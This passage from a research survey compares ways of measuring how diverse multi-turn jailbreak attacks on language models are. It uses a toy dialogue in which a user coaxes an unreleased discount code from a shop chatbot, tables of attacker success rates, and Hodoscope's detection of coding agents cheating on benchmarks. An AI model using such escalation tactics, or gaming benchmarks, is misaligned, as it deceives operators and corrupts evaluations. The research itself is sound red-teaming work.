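Search research gives some reason to favour chunking. Coelho and colleagues cite earlier work in which models designed for long inputs did little better than simpler methods that score passages separately and combine the results. But a search engine can succeed by finding one relevant passage, while measuring diversity requires comparing whole conversations. The relevant passages in that benchmark also tend to come early, which limits what a longer window could add, so the result is weak evidence about how to embed attacks whose decisive turn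 comes last.

Late chunking encodes the whole text first and then averages the token vectors within each chunk. Each chunk's vector can thus reflect its context, which helps with messages such as "and the second one?" that mean little on their own. However, the text must still fit into the window, and a chunk's position affects its vector. Schuhmacher and colleagues applied late chunking to three English articles with jina-v3 and compared each article's vector with the one it received when embedded alone. The similarity was 0.92 for the first article, 0.67 for the second and 0.72 for the third. In a conversation, some of this change could be useful context, but with unrelated articles it looks more like interference.

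### Keeping the end or leaving out the replies

If the point of an attack comes last, it seems natural to keep the end of the transcript instead of the beginning. In the shop example, this gives the distances a red-teamer would want. The last two turns are (b, c) in both P and R, (b, a) in Q and (b, d) in T. If the encoder adds up the vectors, R is at distance 0 from P, while Q and T are both at distance 0.5.

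The method does well here because these dialogues differ in their last two turns. Suppose another user starts by falsely claiming to be a member of staff, then uses the fictional framing and makes the direct request. The last two turns would again be (b, c), so this user would appear identical to the user in P, even though the false claim may be why the chatbot cooperates.

A more basic problem with real transcripts is that the last 512 tokens might contain nothing the attacker wrote. In the GPT-4o example, the final reply alone averages about 620 tokens.

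Leaving out the replies is the better choice for measuring an attacker's diversity, and it also solves most of the length problem. It cuts the GPT-4o example from 2,649 tokens to 160, which fits even in a 256-token window. Position bias remains, but at this length researchers can easily embed the messages separately as well and check whether the result changes.

Without the target's replies, the attacker's messages can lose their context. Two attackers might both ask for more detail, one after a refusal and the other after the target has already given half the answer. Their messages would look the same, but the conversations would be at different stages of escalation. One compromise is to keep the first 50 tokens of each reply, which will often show whether the target refused. In the example, this gives 360 tokens, which fits within a 512-token window, but whether it improves a diversity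 score is an open question.

For agents, the equivalent is to drop tool output, such as file contents and search results, and keep the agent's own messages and actions. The result may still be too long. If tool output makes up 90% of a 100,000-token run, the remaining 10,000 tokens exceed an 8,192-token window. Dropping tool output can also remove the explanation for what an agent did. An agent that deletes a file following instructions in an error message has behaved differently from one that deletes it unprompted, and a record of actions alone would not show the difference.

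Researchers can check how much a set-up loses before they rely on it. They can replace only the attacker's first message in a sample of transcripts and measure how far each embedding moves. Then they can restore the first message and do the same with the attacker's last message. If the embeddings move much less the second time, the diversity score will mostly reflect how conversations begin. If they don't move at all, the last message probably never reached the encoder.

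## Averaging turns, matching turns and aligning sequences

Embedding each turn separately produces a list of vectors for each conversation, and these lists may differ in length. Measuring diversity then requires a way to calculate the distance between two lists. Researchers can pool each list into a single vector, or compare the turns that hold the same position in both conversations. A more flexible option is to match turns in order while allowing one turn to match several in the other conversation.

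In the shop example, the rule should place R (P with a slower start) close to P, and should place Q (P reversed) and T (P with a false claim at the end) further away.

### Averaging the turns

Mean pooling represents a conversation with n turn embeddings by their average:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} x_t$$

The distance between two conversations is the cosine distance between their averages. P and Q contain the same three turns, so both average to (a + b + c)/3 and their distance is 0. R averages to (2a + b + c)/4, which gives

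$$d(\bar{P}, \bar{R}) = 1 - \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}\,\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.06$$

T shares two of its three turns with P, and their distance is 0.33.

Mean pooling thus handles R and T well but cannot separate P from Q, because an average does not depend on the order of its terms. A conversation that builds up to a request gets the same vector as one with the same messages in reverse. This is somewhat less of a problem in real conversations, because people word a message differently depending on what came before it. A user who opens by asking for the code would probably phrase the request differently from a user who has just told a story about a shop. But these differences in wording may be small compared with the content the two messages share.

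Averaging also makes long conversations look alike. If every turn is a random choice among the four kinds, two three-turn conversations are about 0.46 apart on average, while two thirty-turn conversations are about 0.09 apart. This happens because an average of thirty random turns is nearly always close to the average of all four kinds. A score based on mean pooling can therefore make an attacker look repetitive just because its conversations are long.

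### Giving both speakers equal weight

Pooling can also correct the imbalance between an attacker's short messages and a target's long replies. Averaging over turns instead of tokens gives every message the same weight, regardless of its length.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dial2vec*, proposed speaker-level pooling, which averages each speaker's token vectors separately and then adds the averages:

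$$e = \sum_{r=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|S_r|} \sum_{i \in S_r} h_i$$

K is the number of speakers, S_r is the set of tokens that speaker r wrote, and h_i is the vector of token i.

The effect on a red-teaming transcript could be large. In the earlier X-Teaming conversation with GPT-4o, the attacker writes about 6% of the tokens. Suppose again that two attackers take completely different approaches but get identical replies, and that the attacker's and target's vectors are perpendicular. The distance between the two conversations is then 0.004 if the encoder averages over tokens and 0.5 with speaker-level pooling.

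Liu and colleagues measured a much smaller effect. They checked whether dialogues about the same subject got similar vectors, using six collections of ordinary dialogues such as hotel bookings. On three tests with a maximum score of 100, speaker-level pooling beat a plain average by 0.26 to 0.34 points. Their training method mattered far more, since the complete system beat the strongest earlier one by 8.7 to 13.8 points.

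The gain was small, but it might be larger for red-teaming. The test dialogues averaged only 82 to 182 words, so neither speaker is likely to have dominated them the way a language model's replies dominate an attack transcript. However, the tests covered only the subject of a dialogue, and adding two averages doesn't restore the order of the turns.

### Adding the spread and selected turns

Statistics pooling keeps more information about the turns than the mean alone by joining several summaries into one longer vector. These might be the mean, the standard deviation of each coordinate across the turns, and the embeddings of selected steps, such as the first and last. The standard deviation helps distinguish a conversation that jumps between very different messages from one that stays close to a single theme, even if both have the same mean.

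The standard deviation doesn't depend on order either, so with only the mean and standard deviation, P and Q are still at distance 0, while R is 0.02 from P and T is 0.33. Adding the first and last turns separates P from Q. The distances from P are then 0.01 for R, 0.44 for T and 0.67 for Q, which is what a red-teamer would want.

This works in the example largely because P and Q differ at both ends. Two other users might both start with small talk and finish with the direct request, but use the fictional framing and the false claim in opposite orders. Their conversations, (a, b, d, c) and (a, d, b, c), would get identical vectors. The problem is worse for agent runs, because the first and last of a hundred steps reveal little about the order of the other 98.

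Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give the selected turns. In the shop example, these turns supply two-thirds of the combined vector's squared length, so they largely determine the distances.

### Comparing turns in the same position

Same-turn distance respects order by comparing turn 1 with turn 1, turn 2 with turn 2, and so on:

$$d_{\text{same}}(X, Y) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} d(x_t, y_t)$$

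Here m is the number of turns in the shorter conversation. P and Q differ in their first and third turns, so their distance is 2/3. The distance between P and R is also 2/3, because the extra small talk in R pushes every later message back one position. P and T differ only in their last turn, so their distance is 1/3.

The measure separates P from Q but also counts a slower pace as a different path. It even puts R twice as far from P as T is. An attacker could therefore raise its diversity score by opening each conversation with a random number of pleasantries.

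Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TROJail*, used a same-turn score for an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning. Its main reward depends on how harmful the target's final reply is, so an innocent early message can earn credit if it helps the attack later. To measure diversity, they ran several conversations for each goal, embedded the attacker's messages with MiniLMv2, and computed

$$D = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \frac{1}{T_g} \sum_{t=1}^{T_g} \frac{2}{n_{g,t}(n_{g,t}-1)} \sum_{i<j} \frac{1 - \cos(x_{i,t}, x_{j,t})}{2}$$

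G is the set of goals, n_{g,t} is the number of conversations about goal g that reach turn t, and T_g is the number of turns that at least two of those conversations reach. The formula halves cosine distance, so P and Q score 1/3, as do P and R, and P and T score 1/6.

This score ignores any turn that only one conversation in a pair reaches, so a user who stops after small talk and the fictional framing, (a, b), is at distance 0 from P despite never asking for the code. The averages for late turns can also come from very few pairs. Suppose ten conversations reach turn 3 but only two continue through turns 4 and 5. Each of the first three turns is then averaged over 45 pairs, while turns 4 and 5 each have only one. All five turns have equal weight, so 40% of the score depends on two conversations.

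Those two conversations are probably not typical. The TROJail attacker stops as soon as the target's reply counts as harmful enough, so only attacks that have not yet succeeded reach the later turns. The later part of the score is therefore based on different sorts of conversation for attackers with different success rates.

The table shows the results on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Success means at least one of three attempts worked. Jailbreak-R1 is a single-turn attacker trained for diversity.

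| Attacker | Success, HarmBench | Diversity, HarmBench | Success, StrongREJECT | Diversity, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-R1 | 82.3% | 0.199 | 73.6% | 0.214 |
| ActorAttack | 68.5% | 0.237 | 83.0% | 0.261 |
| X-Teaming | 82.0% | 0.238 | 81.3% | 0.248 |
| TROJail | 93.8% | 0.201 | 93.9% | 0.206 |
| TROJail with a diversity reward | 93.0% | 0.248 | 95.1% | 0.249 |

Xiong and colleagues found ActorAttack and X-Teaming almost equally diverse on HarmBench, and ActorAttack more diverse on StrongREJECT. Rahman and colleagues found that X-Teaming's queries were 62% more diverse than ActorAttack's. They compared only successful queries and did not say whether they matched turns by position, while Xiong and colleagues matched turns and do not mention filtering for success. The two teams also attacked different targets, so it is hard to say which difference matters most. Still, X-Teaming's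 lead in diversity seems to depend on the procedure used.

The comparison with Jailbreak-R1 is even weaker, because Jailbreak-R1 is a single-turn attacker. Its score covers only first messages, while TROJail's also covers later ones. If an attacker's messages tend to vary more in later turns, a multi-turn attacker would score higher even if its first messages were as repetitive as a single-turn attacker's.

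The diversity reward raised TROJail's score by 23% on HarmBench and 21% on StrongREJECT but hardly changed its success rate. This is encouraging, but the reward was partly based on cosine similarity between embeddings, which the score also measures. Training could have raised the score through new wording, a different pace or new strategies, and we can't tell which from the score alone. Applying the same formula after intent erasure can reduce one source of confusion.

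### Variation within one conversation

A follow-up to *SEMA* uses a formula that looks similar but answers a different question. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, trained an attacker that reads each reply and decides for itself when to stop. They wanted to know whether multi-turn attackers succeed by repeating one framing turn after turn. They therefore measured how much the attacker's messages vary within a single conversation. If X contains n messages from the attacker, with n at least 2, its cross-turn score is

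$$V(X) = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{s<t} d(x_s, x_t)$$

An attacker's overall score is the average over its conversations.

P, Q and T each have a cross-turn score of 1, because all their turns differ. R scores 5/6, because one of its six pairs consists of two turns of small talk. An attacker that repeated P a hundred times would still have a cross-turn score of 1, but its same-turn score would be 0. Conversely, three conversations that run (a, a, a), (b, b, b) and (c, c, c) have a cross-turn score of 0 and a same-turn score of 1.

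Feng and colleagues tested eleven attackers against five target models, using the encoder all-MiniLM-L12-v2. The table gives each attacker's average over the five targets.

| Attacker | Approach | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Puzzle | Splits the request into fragments | 0.809 | 0.815 |
| Chain of Attack | Steers by relevance to the goal | 0.591 | 0.572 |
| Crescendo | Builds on the target's replies | 0.427 | 0.396 |
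| ActorAttack | Starts from people or things linked to the goal | 0.414 | 0.398 |
| GOAT | Picks from a list of strategies | 0.387 | 0.348 |
| SEMA-Auto | Learns when to continue and when to stop | 0.362 | 0.325 |
| X-Teaming | Follows and revises a plan | 0.341 | 0.330 |
| TROJail | Learns from the final reply | 0.310 | 0.272 |
| TRACE | Learns how much each turn contributed | 0.297 | 0.247 |
| SEMA | Writes all messages in advance | 0.218 | 0.222 |
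| Foot-in-the-Door | Raises the risk slightly each turn | 0.213 | 0.218 |

The highest and lowest scores show how hard the measure is to interpret. Jigsaw Puzzle scores highest because it sends fragments of a few characters, which are unlike one another but carry little meaning. Feng and colleagues attribute Foot-in-the-Door's lowest score to its small steps, which keep neighbouring messages similar. A low score can thus come from careful escalation, although Crescendo also escalates gradually and scores twice as high.

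Crescendo also shows that cross-turn variation and diversity between attacks don't always go together. Ren and colleagues found clearly less diversity between Crescendo's runs than between ActorAttack's, but the two attackers have nearly equal cross-turn variation. Crescendo's messages seem to change a lot within a conversation, but in much the same way in every run.

Failed attacks may also raise the score. TROJail got its highest cross-turn score, 0.380, against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AdvBench, where only 4.8% of its attacks succeeded and its conversations averaged 9.6 turns. The attacker may have kept trying new approaches after each refusal, or it may have drifted away from the goal. The average includes failed conversations, so the score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

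Among the attackers trained with reinforcement learning, SEMA-Auto has the highest average on both benchmarks. Feng and colleagues take a high score as a sign that an attacker asks in a different way each turn, but several of their printed examples keep one fictional pretext throughout. SEMA-Auto's conversations are also short, averaging 2.7 turns on AdvBench, and at least half of its successful ones have no more than two. A two-message conversation contributes one pair and a one-message conversation is excluded, whereas every SEMA conversation has seven messages and contributes 21 pairs.

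### Letting one conversation run slower

Alignment addresses the main weakness of same-turn distance. The standard method is dynamic time warping, which matches the turns of two conversations in order but lets one turn match several consecutive turns in the other. Every turn must have at least one match, and the two first turns must match each other, as must the two last turns. The method finds the alignment with the smallest total cosine distance between matched turns.

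It does so by filling in a table. If C(i, j) is the lowest cost of aligning the first i turns of X with the first j turns of Y, then

$$C(i,j) = d(x_i, y_j) + \min\{C(i-1,j),\; C(i,j-1),\; C(i-1,j-1)\}$$

The calculation starts by setting C(0, 0) to 0 and every other entry in row 0 or column 0 to infinity. The distance is the entry for the two complete conversations.

For P and R, the alignment pairs the single turn of small talk in P with both turns of small talk in R. It also pairs the two fictional framings and the two direct requests, so the distance is 0. For P and Q, the alignment must pair the first turns with each other and the last turns with each other, and each pair adds 1 to the distance. The fictional framings in the middle add nothing, so the distance is 2. P and T differ only in their last turn, so their distance is 1.

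Dynamic time warping therefore gives the answers a red-teamer would want, but in real conversations two messages of the same kind would not be at distance 0. Suppose they are at distance 0.2. The alignment of P and R has four matches and a total distance of 0.8, while that of P and T has a total of 1.4. The total also grows with length, so two thirty-turn conversations with the same path would be at distance 6. Dividing by the number of matches corrects for this, and gives 0.2 for P and R, 0.47 for P and T, and 0.2 for the two long conversations.

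The method can also ignore differences in pace that matter. With the simplified vectors, a user who makes small talk for twenty turns and then follows P is at distance 0 from P, but a target model might well react differently after twenty friendly messages. Researchers can limit the effect by allowing matches only between turns whose positions differ by at most a set number, for example two. R would still be at distance 0 from P, but the conversation with twenty turns of small talk would no longer match.

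Some tools for analysing distances don't work reliably with dynamic time warping, because it breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For example, if turns a and b are at distance 1, then (a) is at distance 1 from (a, b), and (a, b) is at distance 1 from (b, b, b), but (a) is at distance 3 from (b, b, b). Mean pairwise distance is unaffected. The Vendi score requires a similarity matrix without negative eigenvalues, which similarities derived from dynamic time warping do not guarantee.

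None of the multi-turn diversity scores described so far uses alignment. The reasons to use it come from how it works and from small examples like this one. It is not yet known how much it would change published rankings.

### Comparing labels or a single measure of progress

Edit distance compares sequences of labels instead of vectors. A person or a classifier first assigns each turn to a category, such as small talk or direct request. The distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to change one sequence of labels into the other. P is at distance 1 from R (one insertion) and distance 2 from Q (two substitutions).

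P also becomes T with one substitution, so R and T are equally far from P. An extra turn of small talk counts as much as a switch from asking for the code to impersonating staff. Researchers could fix this by giving a smaller weight to edits that repeat the previous label, but they would then have to choose that weight. The labels also hide differences within a category. Two fictional framings get the same label even if one is a detective story and the other a training exercise for new employees.

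Another method reduces each turn to one number. Xiong and colleagues measured how similar each of the target's replies was to the attacker's original goal. On average, the similarity rose steadily over successful conversations but not over failed ones. The harmfulness of the replies was less informative about progress because it jumped only at the end. Such a curve records the pace of an escalation but not the strategy. Two attackers could approach the same goal at the same speed, one through fiction and the other through false authority, and produce the same curve.

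The table compares the methods on the shop dialogues. Distances are comparable only within a row, because the methods use different scales.

| Method | P and R (same path, slower) | P and Q (reversed) | P and T (different ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 0.06 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.02 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mean, standard deviation, first and last turns | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
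| Same-turn distance, not halved | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Dynamic time warping, total cost | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 1 | 2 | 1 |

### Predicting whether an agent succeeds

Mean pooling performs well in a large experiment with agents, although it looks poor in the shop example. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) compared several representations of agents' runs by how well each predicts success on three benchmarks. In τ²-Bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, a retailer or a telecoms company. In BFCLv3, it calls software functions over several turns. In AgentClinic, it plays a doctor who questions a patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis.

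They ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini 50 times on each task, and kept the tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They embedded every action and every observation separately with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, then built three kinds of representation:

- The pooled representation is the average of all the vectors in a run. A classifier then looks for a boundary, possibly a curved one, between successful and failed runs of the same task.
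- The clustered representation groups similar steps into states and turns each run into a sequence of state labels. One classifier uses only how often each state occurs. Others also use pairs of consecutive states or sequences of up to five.
- The learned representation comes from Precog-RM, a small neural network that trains on other tasks to bring runs with the same outcome together and push runs with different outcomes apart. For a new task, it compares each run with the average successful run and the average failed run.

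For each test task, the classifiers and Precog-RM could use about 33 runs with known outcomes. The table shows the probability that a method ranks a random successful run above a random failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Model | Pooled | States without order | Pairs of states | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.928 | 0.860 | 0.868 | 0.950 |
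| τ²-Bench | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.930 |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5-mini | 0.891 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| BFCLv3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.830 | 0.857 | 0.854 | 0.876 |
| BFCLv3 | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.926 | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| BFCLv3 | GPT-5-mini | 0.927 | 0.913 | 0.948 | 0.873 |
| AgentClinic | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.773 | 0.688 | 0.676 | 0.777 |
| AgentClinic | Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.849 | 0.792 | 0.782 | 0.865 |
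| AgentClinic | GPT-5-mini | 0.772 | 0.768 | 0.735 | 0.781 |

The pooled vectors scored well, from 0.77 to 0.93, so averaging all the steps of a run evidently keeps a good deal of information about what happened. The learned representation had the highest score in seven of the nine conditions.

Taking order into account helped little. Classifiers that use order beat the learned representation in only one condition, GPT-5-mini on BFCLv3. The pooled vectors and the unordered states also beat it there, so the learned representation's lack of order information cannot explain the whole gap. In the two clustered columns, pairs of states did better than unordered states in three conditions, worse in five and the same in one. Sequences of up to five states did worse than pairs in eight of the nine conditions, perhaps because 33 runs contain too few examples of each longer sequence.

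The learned model did not benefit from order either. When Gill and colleagues trained a version that received each step's position, the score on τ²-Bench fell from 0.906 to 0.814. Shuffling the steps of the test runs lowered its score only to 0.811, so this version barely used the positions. Removing the layers that let each step's vector depend on the others lowered the original model's score to 0.803. Which steps occur together therefore seems to matter more than their order.

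Order can matter for escalation paths in red-teaming, where it is often what researchers want to measure. On τ²-Bench, by contrast, success depends on the final state of a database and on whether the agent told the customer the required information, so different orders of the same actions can often succeed. The text of a step can also reveal what came before it. If a system reports that a purchase has already been cancelled, a reader can tell that the cancellation came earlier even when the steps are shuffled.

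Pooled actions alone predicted success about as well as pooled observations alone, with gaps of at most 0.041. Adding the model's private reasoning did not help in the one condition that Gill and colleagues tested. The learned representation generalized to models not seen in training, but on unfamiliar benchmarks it did no better than an untrained network, so a diversity score built on such a representation would probably need new training for each domain.

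AgentClinic was the hardest benchmark, partly because a model can often reach the diagnosis from its own medical knowledge. Gill and colleagues kept only cases where the model succeeded clearly less often without access to tests, and they removed the final step, which states the diagnosis. Even so, a run's questions and answers often didn't show whether the diagnosis would be right.

### Why good predictions do not validate a diversity score

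Pooled vectors can predict success very well and still measure diversity poorly. If one direction in the embedding space separates successful runs from failed ones, a classifier can learn to use only that direction. Mean pairwise distance is not trained, so it reflects every difference between the vectors, including those caused by length, wording and customer names.

The learned representation has the opposite problem, because its training removes variety that doesn't affect the outcome. If the users in P, Q and T all obtain the discount code, a representation trained only to predict success could put all three dialogues at the same point, giving them a diversity of 0. It would probably also put P far from a conversation in which the user sent the same messages but got a refusal because the chatbot's replies vary at random.

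A direct test of a diversity score would use sets of conversations whose variety is known in advance, much as Su and colleagues did with single sentences. A researcher could build two sets with the same intents and lengths, one repeating a single path at different speeds and the other mixing several paths, and check whether the score ranks the second set higher.

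## Embedding a summary instead of the transcript

The methods so far embed the conversation's own text, whole or in pieces. Another option is to have a language model read the conversation and answer a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants. The encoder then receives only the answer, usually a sentence or two, and researchers compare or cluster the resulting vectors. X-Teaming's plans are also short texts that stand in for conversations, but the attacker writes them before the conversation starts, whereas a summary describes what happened.

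### How Clio works

The model case is Clio, which Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models without employees reading their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four main steps:

1. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers questions about each conversation. Each answer is a "facet", such as the user's request or the language. A program can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns, without a model. Free-text answers have at most two sentences and leave out names and other proper nouns.
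2. An encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns the answer to one of the questions into a vector.
3. The k-means algorithm divides the vectors into a chosen number of clusters, each around its own average.
4. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster after reading 50 answers from inside it and 50 similar answers from outside, and then helps to arrange the clusters in a hierarchy.

A diversity score needs only the first two steps, because the vectors can go straight into mean pairwise distance or the Vendi score.

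Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by hand and on synthetic data. Reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. For an end-to-end test, Claude wrote 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, where random guessing would get 5%. On a similar set about harmful or unethical subjects, it assigned 84% correctly.

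These results are good for topics, but they don't show whether Clio could separate conversations on the same topic that develop differently, for example by escalating in different ways.

### The question decides what counts as different

Tamkin and colleagues point out that the summary prompt affects which conversations end up close together. The table gives plausible answers to three questions about the shop dialogues.

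| Question | P | Q | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user want? | An unreleased discount code | Same as P | Same as P | Same as P |
| Which techniques does the user try? | Small talk, a fictional framing and a direct request | Same as P | Same as P | Small talk, a fictional framing and a false claim to be staff |
| How does the user's approach change from turn to turn? | Moves from small talk to a fictional framing, then asks directly | Asks directly, then tries a fictional framing, then retreats to small talk | Makes small talk for two turns, moves to a fictional framing, then asks directly | Moves from small talk to a fictional framing, then claims to be staff |

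With the first question, any set of attacks on a single goal has a diversity near 0, however varied the attacks are. The second question separates T from P, but only the third separates Q from P, and it keeps R close to P.

The usual reason for summarising first comes from topic analysis. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system modelled on Clio, explains that summaries bring together conversations with similar content but different structure. That helps when counting topics, but it is a drawback when researchers want to measure structure.

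Even with the third question, an encoder could place the answers for P and Q close together, because they use much the same words in a different order. Asking for an overall description, such as "a gradual build-up" or "a retreat after an early request", might help because the two answers would then use different words, but this is a guess.

### Evidence that summaries help

*A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) compared transcripts with summaries of how a conversation unfolds, using 50 debates from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people try to change each other's opinions. Each debate had a human-written summary that described its tone, its tactics and how these changed, but not its subject. Hua, Chernogor and colleagues had collected the summaries for *How Did We Get Here?* (2024) from pairs of annotators, in which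 one annotator wrote the summary while discussing it with the other.

For each debate, a language model wrote two new conversations, the first from the debate's own summary and the second from the summary of a paired debate with a different outcome. In each pair, one debate ended in a personal attack and the other did not. A method passes if it rates the original debate as more similar to the first conversation than to the second, so guessing would pass half the time. In the "misleading topic" condition, the first conversation followed a similar course to the original debate but had a new topic, while the second followed a different course but kept the original topic.

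| Method | Same topic | Different topic | Misleading topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of transcripts | 52% | 50% | 2% |
| Cosine similarity of summaries | 66% | 74% | 66% |
| Language model rates two transcripts | 58% | 68% | 44% |
| Language model rates two summaries | 80% | 72% | 56% |
| Ordered events compared with ordered events | 86% | 80% | 84% |
| Ordered events compared with transcript | 92% | 94% | 86% |

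Transcript embeddings did no better than chance when the topic gave no clue. When the topic was misleading, they passed in only one of the 50 cases, so they reflected almost nothing but topic. Embedding machine-written summaries instead fixed much of this problem but still failed in a quarter to a third of cases.

The last two methods split one summary into an ordered list of events. A language model then scores how well the other conversation matches each event, in that order. These methods did much better than summary embeddings, which suggests that the summaries contained information about order that a single vector lost. Using a language model as the judge doesn't fully explain the gap, because a model that rated two summaries directly did worse than these methods, especially when the topic was misleading.

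The test probably favours summaries somewhat. The new conversations came from summaries, so a summary could express whatever made them similar or different. The encoder also cut transcripts off at 256 tokens, so summaries may have done better partly because they fit within that limit. With only 50 cases, a result of 66% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) also provides some evidence from agents. It presents a tool that helps people find suspicious behaviour by comparing groups of runs, such as those of different models on one benchmark. A language model describes each action and its likely purpose in about 20 words, omitting the names of files and software libraries. The tool embeds the descriptions and ranks actions that are unusually common in one group. The table shows, for three coding benchmarks, how many actions a reviewer had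 to read on average before reaching a confirmed case of cheating.

| Set-up | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With summaries | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With summaries, weaker summariser and different encoder | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Summaries clearly improved the ranking on SWE-bench, where the ranking without them was no better than random order. On the other two benchmarks, the gain was small compared with the variation between repetitions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that raw actions cluster by the software project an agent is working on, much as the debate transcripts clustered by topic.

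### What a summary can omit or invent

In Clio's manual review, the model's main error was omitting some of the user's requests in long conversations with several topics. It typically kept the more harmful ones. If a summariser dropped the harmless turns from a conversation that escalated slowly, it might describe that conversation in the same words as one that opened with the harmful request.

Jung and colleagues' results also suggest that summaries miss relevant events. When they compared one conversation's list of events with the other's full transcript instead of its list, the method passed more of the 50 cases in all three conditions (three, seven and one more, respectively).

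Summarising smaller pieces should reduce omissions. In the SWE-bench data, only 79 of one model's 4,006 actions used a command that displays a project's past changes, but they formed a visible cluster because each action had its own summary. A two-sentence summary of the whole run could easily have skipped them. For dialogues, researchers could summarise each turn but would then have to pool or align the results.

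Tamkin and colleagues warn that a summariser can also invent details, though they don't report how often this happens. Invented details could raise a diversity score by making similar conversations look different. Asking a summariser about an agent's motives is probably riskier than asking about its actions. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a case in which an agent had looked up the solution in a project's history, the model treated this as a routine step until they told it about the exploit. A summariser that made the same mistake would attribute an innocent motive to the agent.

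### Similar wording lowers the score

Summaries often share wording that has nothing to do with the conversations. In Clio, every answer about the user's request starts with "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", and the published examples keep this opening. Hodoscope even instructs the model to write nearly identical summaries of equivalent actions. Zhong and colleagues refined this prompt by checking embeddings of 19 sample actions. They also told the model not to repeat rare nouns from an action's output, because such nouns dominate the embeddings and create false clusters.

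Uniform wording does little harm to clustering, which depends on relative distances, but it affects mean pairwise distance more, because that measure uses the distances themselves. A shared opening pulls the vectors together, just as identical chatbot replies do in full dialogues. Under the same rough model, an opening that makes up a third of every summary shrinks all distances by 20%, and one that makes up half shrinks them by 50%. An attacker whose conversations get shorter summaries would appear less diverse, because the opening makes up more of each summary.

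None of these papers measured the effect on a diversity score. Removing the shared opening before embedding is an easy precaution. Researchers should also use the same summary prompt for all the attackers they compare.

### Cost and the choice of summariser

Summarizing each conversation once is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81, including $45 for the summaries. If the conversations were as long as X-Teaming's conversations with GPT-4o, the summaries would cost about $86 at the same 2024 prices. Agent runs cost more to summarize if every action needs its own summary. Running Hodoscope on 11,855 actions cost about $35, or 0.3 cents per action.

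Order-aware comparison takes much more compute because a language model has to examine every pair of conversations in both directions. For 200 conversations, that means 39,800 comparisons, whereas embedding needs only 200 summaries.

The choice of summariser made little difference in two experiments. When Jung and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o, the success rates of summary embeddings changed from 66%, 74% and 66% to 72%, 76% and 64%. Hodoscope worked about as well with GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, as with GPT-5.2. But both experiments tested whether a method could rank or find things, and a new summariser's style might shift every distance without changing the rankings.

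A summariser may avoid describing the harmful content in red-teaming transcripts in detail, producing vague summaries that resemble one another. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness partly explains Clio's lower accuracy on harmful subjects, although poorer synthetic data and overlapping categories probably contributed too. Red-teaming transcripts also contain text written to manipulate language models. The Hodoscope prompt includes a warning to ignore any instructions in the material, which seems a sensible precaution here too.

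### Grouping conversations without embeddings

URANIA, a later system, embeds summaries as Clio does but adds random noise to the clustering and to keyword counts. This gives it differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that no single conversation has much influence on the published results.

Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) use no embeddings in *Calliope*. They argue that Clio and URANIA lose information by compressing detailed summaries into vectors and then having a model reconstruct a description of each cluster. In Calliope, a language model writes a short summary and five keywords for each text. A program counts the keywords, and the model proposes topics based on the most common ones. The model then assigns each summary to a topic, or to none, and the process can repeat within each topic.

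Calliope's summaries also keep more detail than Clio's. Clio's prompt excludes proper nouns, whereas Calliope's calls for exact product names. Two conversations in which users compare different pairs of televisions would probably get almost the same summary from Clio but different ones from Calliope.

Cohen and colleagues found that Calliope described its groups better than URANIA did, and judges preferred its results in side-by-side comparisons. The two systems did about equally well when a judge had to spot a text from another group, so the evidence that Calliope forms better groups is weaker than the evidence that it describes them better. The six test collections contained short requests, tweets, film reviews and news articles, but no long conversations. Calliope cost about $175 on the largest collection, and URANIA cost about $40.

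Calliope provides groups but no distances, so it can't supply a mean pairwise distance. Researchers could instead compute a Vendi score that treats two attacks as identical if they are in the same group and completely different otherwise. If half the attacks fall into one group and a quarter into each of two others, the score is 2.8 effective groups. Calliope can also miss a new kind of attack, because the model proposes topics from common keywords and is allowed to ignore outliers. Researchers should therefore read the conversations that aren't assigned a topic.

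### Checking the summaries

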